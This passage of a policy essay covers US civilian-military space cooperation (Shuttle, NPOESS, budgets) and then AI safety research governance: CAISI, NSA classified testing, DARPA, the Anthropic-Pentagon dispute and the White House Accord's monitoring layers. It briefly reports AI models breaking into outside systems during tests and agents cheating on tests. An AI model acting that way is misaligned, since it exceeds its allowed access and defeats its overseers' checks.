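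NASA first proposed a cargo bay 14 feet wide and 45 feet long, which it would enlarge later. The Air Force insisted on 15 by 60 feet from the start. It wanted room for its largest payload, the successor to the CORONA reconnaissance satellite, and for some growth. It also expected to launch 149 military payloads between 1981 and 1990, 71 of which would not fit in the smaller bay and would have to fly on Titan rockets. That would have ruined NASA's case for the Shuttle, because its cost estimates worked only if nearly every American payload moved to the Shuttle and the country stopped building other rockets.

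NASA had its own reason to want a large bay. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, the agency hoped to carry parts of a future space station, which required a capacity of about 50,000 pounds. The Air Force wanted up to 65,000 pounds.

The landing requirement was purely military. Reconnaissance satellites often orbit over the poles. A rocket from Florida would have to cross inhabited areas to reach such an orbit, so the Air Force launches south over the Pacific from Vandenberg, its base in California. If a launch went wrong, the Shuttle might have to return to California after one orbit, because the Air Force did not want a secret satellite to land in the Soviet Union.

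During one orbit of about 90 minutes, the Earth turns about 22 degrees and carries Vandenberg nearly 1,300 miles east. A Shuttle returning after one orbit would therefore be far out over the Pacific and would have to glide sideways to reach the base. The Air Force asked for a sideways reach of 1,100 miles, which matches the arithmetic if the figure is in nautical miles. NASA had wanted a much shorter reach, which would have allowed small, straight wings and presumably a cheaper vehicle. The NASA engineer Maxime Faget favored such a design, but NASA switched to larger, triangular wings because it needed the Air Force's political support.

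According to The Space Review, it will probably be many years before anyone knows whether the military's 1970 requirements were logical or wishful. But the landing requirement mattered less than the Air Force expected, because no Shuttle ever launched from Vandenberg.

### Everything on one vehicle

The Air Force had influenced the Shuttle's design but had not promised to rely on it. In 1973 the Pentagon's research director wanted to keep other rockets as a backup. John McLucas, who ran the National Reconnaissance Office in the early 1970s, would not agree to put all of the office's satellites on the Shuttle.

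Civilian officials later committed military payloads to the Shuttle. In 1976 William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told NASA that he expected to launch "essentially all of our military space payloads" on the Shuttle once it had proved itself. Hans Mark, a former director of NASA's Ames laboratory, took over the reconnaissance office the next year. His predecessors had tried to design satellites to fly on either the Shuttle or an ordinary rocket, but Mark required only Shuttle compatibility for the most important ones.

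In November 1981 President Reagan ordered the government to move all its payloads to the Shuttle as quickly as it could, over the objections of Air Force officers. Engineers then modified several national security satellites so that only the Shuttle could carry them.

NASA now had to fly secret missions from a public launch site. The Shuttle made its first flight devoted to a classified military satellite in January 1985. NASA started the public countdown only nine minutes before liftoff and kept the crew's radio conversations private. Through 1992 it flew ten missions for the Defense Department, most of them classified. These flights broke with the press policy NASA had followed since the Mercury program, but reporters covered the other missions as before.

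### Challenger

By 1985 Air Force officers had been looking for some time for a way out of relying on the Shuttle. In 1982 the service faced costs of nearly $300 million for each Shuttle flight. In March 1983 General Richard Henry, the commander of its space division, warned that with a fleet of only four Shuttles, a technical problem could create a backlog lasting months or years. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, called for a rocket to supplement the Shuttle, and his department ordered ten of what became the Titan IV. NASA's leaders took this as a sign that the Air Force lacked faith in the Shuttle, and Day thinks they were right.

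The new rockets were not ready when Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA grounded the other Shuttles for more than two years. Satellites that only the Shuttle could carry piled up in storage around the country. Other rockets failed at about the same time, destroying several reconnaissance satellites. According to Day, the United States had only one reconnaissance satellite in orbit for several years.

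The military returned to its own rockets. The Air Force gave up the Shuttle launch pad at Vandenberg after spending billions of dollars on it and launching nothing from it. Since 2003, federal law has made it national policy to keep at least two kinds of rocket that can launch national security satellites.

Day thinks the experience also made officers distrust joint projects in general. By the time the delays and costs emerged, most of the civilian officials who had negotiated the Shuttle agreements had left government. Many of the colonels who had carried them out were now generals and had to deal with the problems.

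### One weather satellite for everyone

Weather satellites were the next obvious place to save money. Since the 1960s the United States had flown two series over the poles, the civilian successors to TIROS and the Air Force's own satellites. In May 1994 President Clinton ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Air Force to combine them into one program, the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS).

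GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how three agencies divided the work. NOAA managed the program and would operate the satellites. The Air Force bought them, and NASA developed new technology. NOAA and the Defense Department shared the cost, and a committee of senior officials from all three agencies supervised the program.

When the Air Force awarded the main contract in 2002, the plan was to build six satellites for $7 billion. The estimated cost then rose quickly.

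| Date of estimate | Total cost | Satellites planned | First launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | 6 | April 2009 |
| August 2005 | $8.1 billion | 6 | December 2010 |
| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | 4 | January 2013 |
| December 2008 | $13.95 billion | 4 | January 2013 |
| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | 4 | March 2014 |

The cost per satellite more than tripled, from about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion, although the later estimates also covered more years of operation.

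In November 2005 the program was more than 25 percent over its approved cost. Federal law then required the Defense Department to certify that the program was essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do as well. In June 2006 the department certified a smaller program, with four satellites and with nine instruments instead of thirteen. Officials protected ordinary weather forecasting and cut climate research. They kept 39 of the 55 planned kinds of data, dropping sea surface height among others. They later restored a few climate instruments when scientists complained.

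### What went wrong with NPOESS

David Powner, who had followed NPOESS for GAO since 2001, called the three-agency experiment "an epic failure" at a hearing in June 2009. The transcript is in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Continuing Independent Assessment of the National Polar-Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010). His best evidence was that the Pentagon's head of acquisition, the only person who could approve major changes to the program, had never attended a meeting of the supervising committee. The acquisition head sent an Air Force official who could not make those decisions, and he sometimes overturned what the committee had agreed.

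The agencies also wanted different satellites. The Defense Department was satisfied with its existing instruments and would not pay for better ones. NOAA's forecasters were already using data from NASA's more advanced research satellites, so they saw that older standard as a large step backward.

Tom Young, a former head of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, led an independent review of the program. He considered the conflict over priorities the critical issue and thought only the White House could settle it. But his ten findings also included problems a single agency could have had. The budget was more than $1 billion short, managers put cost ahead of mission success, and the program did not belong to an organization that specialized in buying spacecraft. The contractor for the main camera had trouble with its design and workmanship, and the program office delayed other parts of the system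 to pay for repairs.

Paul Broun, the subcommittee's senior Republican, blamed the design. To limit costs, the government had put many instruments on a few satellites, so trouble with one instrument could delay everything else. His point is reasonable, but it does not excuse the management, because the purpose of the merger was to serve every user with the same few satellites.

Young and Powner disagreed about the remedy. Young wanted to keep one program but put one organization in charge, preferably NOAA, with NASA buying the satellites and the military receiving the data. Powner wanted to return to separate programs for the next series of satellites. The White House chose to separate them immediately. In *Restructuring the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (February 1, 2010), it blamed the agencies' "divergent objectives and different acquisition procedures."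 NOAA and NASA took the satellites that cross the equator in the afternoon, and the Defense Department took the early-morning ones. The agencies kept a shared ground system.

GAO expected the separation to bring further delays and costs. NOAA estimated that its own program would cost $11.9 billion for two satellites, including the $2.9 billion it had already spent on NPOESS. It planned to have the first satellite ready in 2015 but launched it in November 2017. The Air Force did worse. Congress ended its replacement program within two years, and the military did not launch a new type of weather satellite until 2024.

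### What the two failures prove

The Air Force's later trouble with weather satellites is a good reason not to blame shared control for everything that went wrong with NPOESS. The same caution applies to the Shuttle, where the Air Force's mistake was to depend on one vehicle. Even if it had owned all four Shuttles, an accident would still have stranded its satellites if it used no other rockets.

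Even so, the merger made that mistake much more likely. NASA could justify the Shuttle's cost only if the military gave up its other rockets, so the backup that the Air Force wanted threatened the program. McNamara had treated such duplication as waste in the 1960s, but after Challenger it looked more like protection against failure.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed a wider set of joint missions in *Assessment of Impediments to Interagency Collaboration on Space and Earth Science Missions* (2011). Its committee found that involving several agencies usually makes a mission more complicated and expensive. A foreign partner can reduce what the United States pays, but a second American agency only adds management costs, because the federal government funds both agencies. The committee recommended that agencies work alone unless they had a strong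 reason not to, such as one agency's unique ability to do part of the job. It also found that projects went better when technical staff had started the cooperation themselves than when officials had ordered it, as Clinton did with NPOESS.

The committee suggested that an agency could buy services from another instead of depending on it as a full partner. NASA had done this successfully in the 1960s, when it bought Atlas missiles from the Air Force, and it had long bought weather satellites for NOAA. In those arrangements, one agency decided what it needed and the other supplied it. The Shuttle and NPOESS are therefore better evidence against giving two agencies control of one project than against civilian-military cooperation.

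They are weaker evidence about secrecy. Nobody at the 2009 hearing blamed classification for the failure of NPOESS. The agencies had not agreed on new rules for protecting the system's information, which could have added $200 million, but that would have been a small part of the overrun.

### The money

The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, an annual government report, gives figures for space spending by NASA and the Defense Department. The table's figures for 1959 to 1969 come from one table in the report, and those for 1996 and 1998 come from another. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, so the last column is the best guide to the balance between the two agencies.

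| Budget year | NASA | Defense | NASA dollars per Defense dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $261 million | $490 million | 0.53 |
| 1961 | $926 million | $814 million | 1.14 |
| 1965 | $5,138 million | $1,574 million | 3.26 |
| 1969 | $3,822 million | $2,013 million | 1.90 |
| 1996 | $12,569 million | $11,514 million | 1.09 |
| 1998 (estimate) | $12,321 million | $12,359 million | 1.00 |
| 2027 (proposed) | $24.9 billion | $71 billion | 0.35 |

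NASA's lead over Defense in space spending was largest during Apollo. Defense passed NASA in the early 1980s, and the two were about equal again by the late 1990s. The official tables have no separate column for spy satellites, so it is hard to tell how much of their cost the Defense figures include.

Neither 2027 figure is final, and the two are not strictly comparable with the earlier figures. The Defense figure is the Space Force's request, from SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Seeks $71 Billion FY2027 Budget* (2026). The NASA figure is a Senate subcommittee's recommendation, from Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026), and it includes NASA's work on aircraft. The White House has asked for deep cuts to civilian space programs, and Congress had not settled the budget by early December 2026.

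The gap is too large for these differences to explain. *Government Spending on Civil Space Topped $42 Billion in FY2026* (Smith, 2026) reports that 19 civilian agencies, including NASA, received a total of $42.6 billion for space in the 2026 budget year, far less than the Space Force alone wants for 2027.

Senators also justify NASA's budget partly by citing competition with other countries. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the 2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, describes the money as a way to maintain "American hegemony in low Earth orbit" and beat China to the moon. Webb and McNamara argued for Apollo in similar terms.

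### The Space Force

Congress created the Space Force within the Department of the Air Force in December 2019. It was the first new armed service since the Air Force in 1947. It took over the Air Force's satellites for navigation, missile warning and communications, along with the launch ranges in Florida and California that NASA also uses. The Army and Navy later transferred some of their satellite work to it.

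The Space Force changed the military's side of the line much more than NASA's. In 1959 the Army and Navy asked for a single military space agency, and McElroy turned them down. Sixty years later Congress created something close to one, though the National Reconnaissance Office remained separate. NASA kept its missions, and the Space Force's budget request covers combat operations in orbit and missile defense, work that the Space Act has always left to the Defense Department.

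### The 2025 order

On August 28, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14343, *Further Exclusions from the Federal Labor-Management Relations Program*, which put NASA on a list of agencies that have "as a primary function intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative, or national security work." The order names all of NASA, not just the offices that handle classified projects.

The order concerns labor law. Federal employees generally have the right to bargain through unions, but the President can exclude an agency if he determines that its primary function is work of this kind and that the bargaining rules are incompatible with national security. Trump therefore had to determine both things about NASA to end bargaining there. About 53 percent of NASA's employees had belonged to a bargaining unit, according to *NASA employees fear worsening conditions*, a Space.com article.

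The same order covered the National Weather Service, the office that examines patents, and the staff who run federal hydroelectric dams, which suggests that the finding had little to do with what NASA does. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the military exception in the Space Act. If defense were NASA's primary function, much of NASA's work would belong to the Pentagon.

Trump did not transfer any of that work, and an executive order cannot amend the Space Act. NASA's duty to publish does not depend on how the President classifies the agency for labor purposes.

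## Who does open AI safety research and defense AI work today?

Private companies do much of the AI safety research in the United States, and several of the largest also sell AI to the Defense Department. The government's civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is small and has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, has been responsible for deciding, through a classified process, which models are unusually good at hacking.

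| Organization | Safety or security work | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified tests of AI models, testing methods | Draft guidance and a few assessments |
| NSA | Classified tests of hacking ability | No publication required |
| DARPA | Research on reliable and secure AI | Papers and software from its open programs |
| AI companies | Training methods, tests, monitoring | Mostly what each company chooses to release |
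| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models, research on controlling them | Research papers and reports on some of the models it tests |

### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it without "safety" in its name. Its official name became CAISSI in the fall of 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

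NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the center. It helps write voluntary standards. It makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with foreign ones, looks for hidden flaws in the foreign ones, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on tests. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation." That last task could conflict with testing, because foreign regulators could cite a worrying result to justify new rules.

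Most of this work measures dangers. Much less concerns how to make AI systems behave as intended, although the center has written about AI agents that cheat on tests. The list does not include a duty to publish results. Since a Commerce Secretary gave the center its present form, a later one could presumably change it without Congress's approval.

An Associated Press investigation, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts the US AI safety center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center got a new director in April 2026, but he was gone within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both officials were anonymous,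 so this claim is less certain than the budget or the vacancy. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money.

### Forty evaluations, few reports

The center depends on companies to let it test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The center had by then renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's directions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that the center had also completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies can give it versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what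 a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly published results from their tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing such reports. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

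The center still publishes some of its work. It has released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai put online in June 2026 for anyone to download. On November 24 it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much better people do at a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with an AI model than without it. Both documents are useful to outside researchers. But GLM-5.2 is easy to report on because the center needs nobody's permission to test it and has no duty to keep the results confidential. Outsiders have more trouble learning about unreleased American models, which only the companies and a few invited testers can examine.

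### TRAINS

The center's closest formal tie to defense is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which it has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

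The members of TRAINS develop tests together, assess risks and try to make models do dangerous things. Their subjects range from nuclear and biological security to "conventional military capabilities." They work together more closely than the Liaison Committee of 1958 allowed, since it could only pass on what NASA and the Pentagon chose to tell it. The arrangement makes practical sense because a civilian tester would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon was correct without help from the Energy Department, and the details of that judgment would probably be classified. It also means that the civilian center does some of its most important work with partners who have good reasons to keep it secret.

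### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the most sensitive testing to the security agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The process also sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."

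The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. He has to consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, but not the Commerce Department. The agencies had to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, only when they designed the process. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The word "appropriate" is undefined here, as it was when Congress gave NASA a duty to publish.

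The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," whom the company and the government choose together. The aim is to let defenders, such as the people who run power grids or banks, find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which industry representatives opposed because it would slow their releases. EDUCAUSE describes the 30 days as ending with public release, but in the signed text they end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer.

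Suppose a company finishes a model that might be able to break into well-defended networks. The company asks for a ruling, the NSA tests the model in secret, and the agency's director designates it. The government then has the model for a month before the chosen partners get it. CAISI may meanwhile test the same model under its own agreement. The order does not require anyone to tell the public that the model crossed the threshold, or where the threshold is. It also does not make the company wait for approval, since it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

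There are reasons to classify such a test. A public one would show attackers what works, and companies could train their models to pass it. The agencies also have offensive interests, since they are to assess how models could serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But these reasons apply better to the test questions than to the framework, which consists of rules for companies and agencies, and the White House kept the framework confidential too. In September a group of advocacy organizations asked Trump to release it and argued that the government should develop such rules openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

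CAISI and the NSA therefore divide their testing mainly by secrecy. Both can test the same model for the same danger, CAISI with unclassified methods and the NSA with classified ones.

### DARPA's open and closed programs

DARPA, which lost most of its space work in 1959, has funded research on AI reliability for years, and much of that research is public. Its Explainable AI program, which began in 2017, funded universities and companies to build AI systems that gave reasons people could follow. A later program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, studied how small changes to an image or a sound can fool a system. Its researchers released their software and test data for anyone to use.

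DARPA also ran a public contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that automatically found and repaired flaws in widely used software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams access to their models, and the finalists released their systems as open-source software. Another DARPA program, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do, which is a basic problem in AI safety research.

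SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is closer to operations. DARPA created it to build a team that attacks the AI in military systems to learn how an enemy might do so. The agency has publicly described the program's purpose, but publishing its detailed findings would be riskier, because a report on how to blind a particular drone would help anyone who wanted to blind it.

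DARPA usually sets publication rules contract by contract. If it accepts a project as fundamental research, the researchers can normally publish without asking permission. On other projects, they have to submit papers for review first, even when the work is unclassified. A university group and a weapons company in the same program can therefore work under different rules. Academic researchers have a good deal of freedom under this system, but it comes from a contract rather than a law like NASA's.

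### The companies and the Pentagon

Companies own the most capable AI models and employ many of the people who study how to control them, whereas NASA and the military services owned or paid for nearly all the important rockets of the 1960s. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI that could help with military work. All four also have testing agreements with CAISI. AI companies' ties to the military grew closer in February 2026, when SpaceX, a major military launch contractor, bought xAI.

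The companies with these contracts still publish safety papers on how to train models to be honest and how to detect when they are not. The contracts do not turn this work into defense research, but the same methods make a military system more dependable, and defense customers can put pressure on the companies.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how strong that pressure can be. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI models. Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law already limited what it could do, and that a contractor should not decide how the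 military operates.

On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's actions, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

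The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should set military policy, and it could have bought from someone else. The supply-chain label is harder to defend, because the dispute was over contract terms, not sabotage. Amodei's claim about reliability was technical, and tests could have supported or undermined it. This is troubling for safety research, because a smaller company that watched the dispute might keep such a finding to itself.

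The dispute did not end Anthropic's other dealings with the government. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) lists Anthropic among four companies that reviewed the testing framework with White House officials in early August.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies can also keep safety evidence secret for reasons other than classification. A company might let an outside evaluator study its internal data to judge how much AI is speeding up its research. This matters for safety because the faster a company's models improve, the less time it has to find and fix their faults.

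Before the evaluator publishes its conclusion, the company removes the most informative evidence, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up too.

That reason could be partly about safety, since the company might sincerely want to avoid a faster race. But a company that only wanted to keep its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell how much each motive mattered. The missing pages would contain no government secrets, so no official could declassify them.

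If the evaluator said that evidence was missing, its readers would still be better off than the readers of NASA's false U-2 statements in 1960, who had no such warning. But the evaluator's readers would have to trust its judgment, because other researchers could not repeat the analysis.

Companies can also keep internal warnings quiet, much as NASA did with Samuel Phillips's harsh review before the Apollo fire. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings from the newspaper.

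A California statute signed in September 2025 limited this kind of secrecy by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. Companies could still withhold a good deal of evidence, because the statute let them leave out trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is also a government body. It has moved closer to national security but has kept publishing what it learns from its tests. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and told it to focus on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than on bias or free speech. They also announced closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research arm, and a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

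The institute continued its open work after the change. It gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on about two years of testing and described how quickly models were improving at hacking, among other things. Because the report is public, outside researchers can question it. The NSA's assessments may well be better informed, but the public cannot scrutinize them the same way.

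Executive Order 14409 assigns the danger of hacking to a classified process, and the British institute has also tested American companies' models. So neither the subject nor an institute's ties to defense can fully explain CAISI's silence. The British institute has about eight times as much money, which may explain some of it. Political caution may explain more, but the evidence for that is weak.

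### The White House Accord

The United States also relies on promises from the companies. On September 29, 2026, after several of them disclosed that their models had gotten into outside systems during tests, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

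None of the four layers involves telling the public anything. The auditor's report goes to the board, which can keep it private. The Accord creates no new legal duties, though it allows that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding," and Amodei called it "a start." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define their own oversight. The four layers could still improve safety inside a company, especially if the auditor is good and the board listens, but outside researchers would have no way of knowing whether they had.

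A White House task force oversees the Accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and one of its vice chairmen is Emil Michael, who joined the Pentagon in 2025 as its head of research. The government has therefore put an intelligence official in charge of following up promises about commercial products.

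On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its board committee's first review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Of these items, the companies have promised to announce only the roadmap, and each company can decide how much detail to include.

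## Would a line like that of 1958 work for AI safety research?

A line like the one drawn in 1958 could keep much AI safety research open, including most methods for understanding and testing AI models. It would not settle what to do with the results of the most sensitive tests. The US civilian AI center also lacks much of what NASA had in 1958, since it is tiny and no law requires it to publish.

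Few people who write about AI discuss the 1958 division. Many have proposed a Manhattan Project, an Apollo program or a CERN for AI, and most of them take a position on secrecy. But they usually have one large project in mind, so they don't ask how a civilian agency and a military one should divide the work.

### Manhattan or Apollo

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, under the Army. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, responded that Apollo was a better model because it was public and led by civilians. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so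 the argument did not come from people hostile to military AI. They estimated that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $100 billion a year today.

Their main concern is public trust. They think nuclear power lost it partly because people associated it with weapons, and that a secret military AI project would make people distrust AI too. They also doubt that secrecy would work, since knowledge of how to build these systems has already spread around the world. Their program would fund safety research, protect expensive models from theft and test for threats to national security. Some of that work would have to be secret, and they do not say who would decide which parts.

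Apollo could be open partly because the most secret space work was done elsewhere. Chessen and Martell recommend the open half of the American space effort as a model for AI, but don't say where secret AI work belongs. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, also draws on Eisenhower, but on his warning about the arms industry rather than his decision to create a civilian space agency. Frazier wants national policy to favor peaceful uses of AI and wants the military to rely only on thoroughly tested models.

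The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) comes closer to drawing a line. It proposes a joint venture between the government and the leading companies, under the Energy Department or another civilian agency, with three tiers of research. Companies could continue low-risk work as before. For medium-risk work, such as developing a model somewhat more powerful than the best of the time, they would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and accept outside audits. High-risk work could take place only in secure government data centers, some of them top secret. Other government centers would let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models.

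This plan divides research by how dangerous it is, regardless of its purpose, and keeps both the open and the secret parts under one civilian agency. It resembles the Atomic Energy Commission more than NASA. The Commission oversaw open physics research at Brookhaven and secret weapons design at Los Alamos. The plan's weakness is that officials would have to guess how dangerous research is before anyone has done it.

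*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government-run AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk team. A board with authority from Congress could stop the project from training a new model. These checks operate inside the project, so they could work even if outside researchers saw none of its work.

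### A CERN for AI

Many countries jointly fund CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that publishes its results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes global sharing of results as part of the case for it.

People have since used the name "CERN" for quite different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a CERN for useful applications from a CERN for AI safety, which would study how to understand and control AI systems. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants a transparent civilian body that would eventually lead the world in building advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a narrower safety project with its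 own computers and engineers, which would study companies' models by agreement with them.

The most secretive plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which would put advanced AI development in some of the most secure facilities on Earth and prohibit departing scientists from doing similar work elsewhere. It concedes that centralizing and suppressing safety research could be inefficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Overton Brooks said much the same about space research in 1961. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) takes a middle position, favoring international safety research but warning that joint work could spread dual-use technology. It would therefore limit membership and protect the information.

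The name "CERN" is therefore a poor guide to how open a project would be, and so is "ARPA". The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* bases a European plan on ARPA's way of organizing research, and the plan's aims include transparency and democratic accountability.

The forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that the bottleneck is enforcement and that a research center with no power over companies would not change their incentives. That is probably true, but it is an argument for adding a regulator, which would still need reliable tests and outsiders to check them.

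### The five features

| Feature | NASA in 1958 | Nearest counterpart in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian body with its own facilities | Three laboratories and about 8,000 staff | CAISI | Large secure computers and a right to study the best models |
| Duty to publish | Section 203(a)(3) of the Space Act | None | A law that makes publication the default |
| Defense exception | Weapons, military operations and defense research | None | A general rule of civilian control for it to limit |
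| Named judge | The President, if either agency head appeals | The director of the NSA, for hacking ability only | A judge outside the agencies involved |
| Exchange of findings | Required in both directions | TRAINS and a clearinghouse for software flaws | A duty to inform the civilian body |

CAISI has about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. One draft bill would authorize $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger center with its own secure computers, costing $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Before it became NASA, NACA spent around $100 million a year, or more than $1 billion in today's dollars. A safety center could manage with much less than the AI companies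 spend, because it mainly needs to examine advanced models rather than train them.

Some lawmakers have also considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. The Energy Department has powerful computers and nuclear expertise. A move to Defense would revive the arrangement that most of Eisenhower's scientific advisers opposed in 1957.

The lack of a duty to publish has already mattered. In June 2026, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model tests, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that published tests help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. In August, Representative Khanna, a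 Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026).

Both could only ask. Under a rule like the Space Act's, officials would have needed a legal ground for withholding the reports, such as classification. They might have found one, and nobody outside NASA could enforce its duty to publish either. But they would have had to decide about specific reports, and Congress could then have questioned those decisions. Transformer describes a bill that would write CAISI's present role into law, making the center harder to abolish. But a legal role without a duty to publish would not have prevented the June order.

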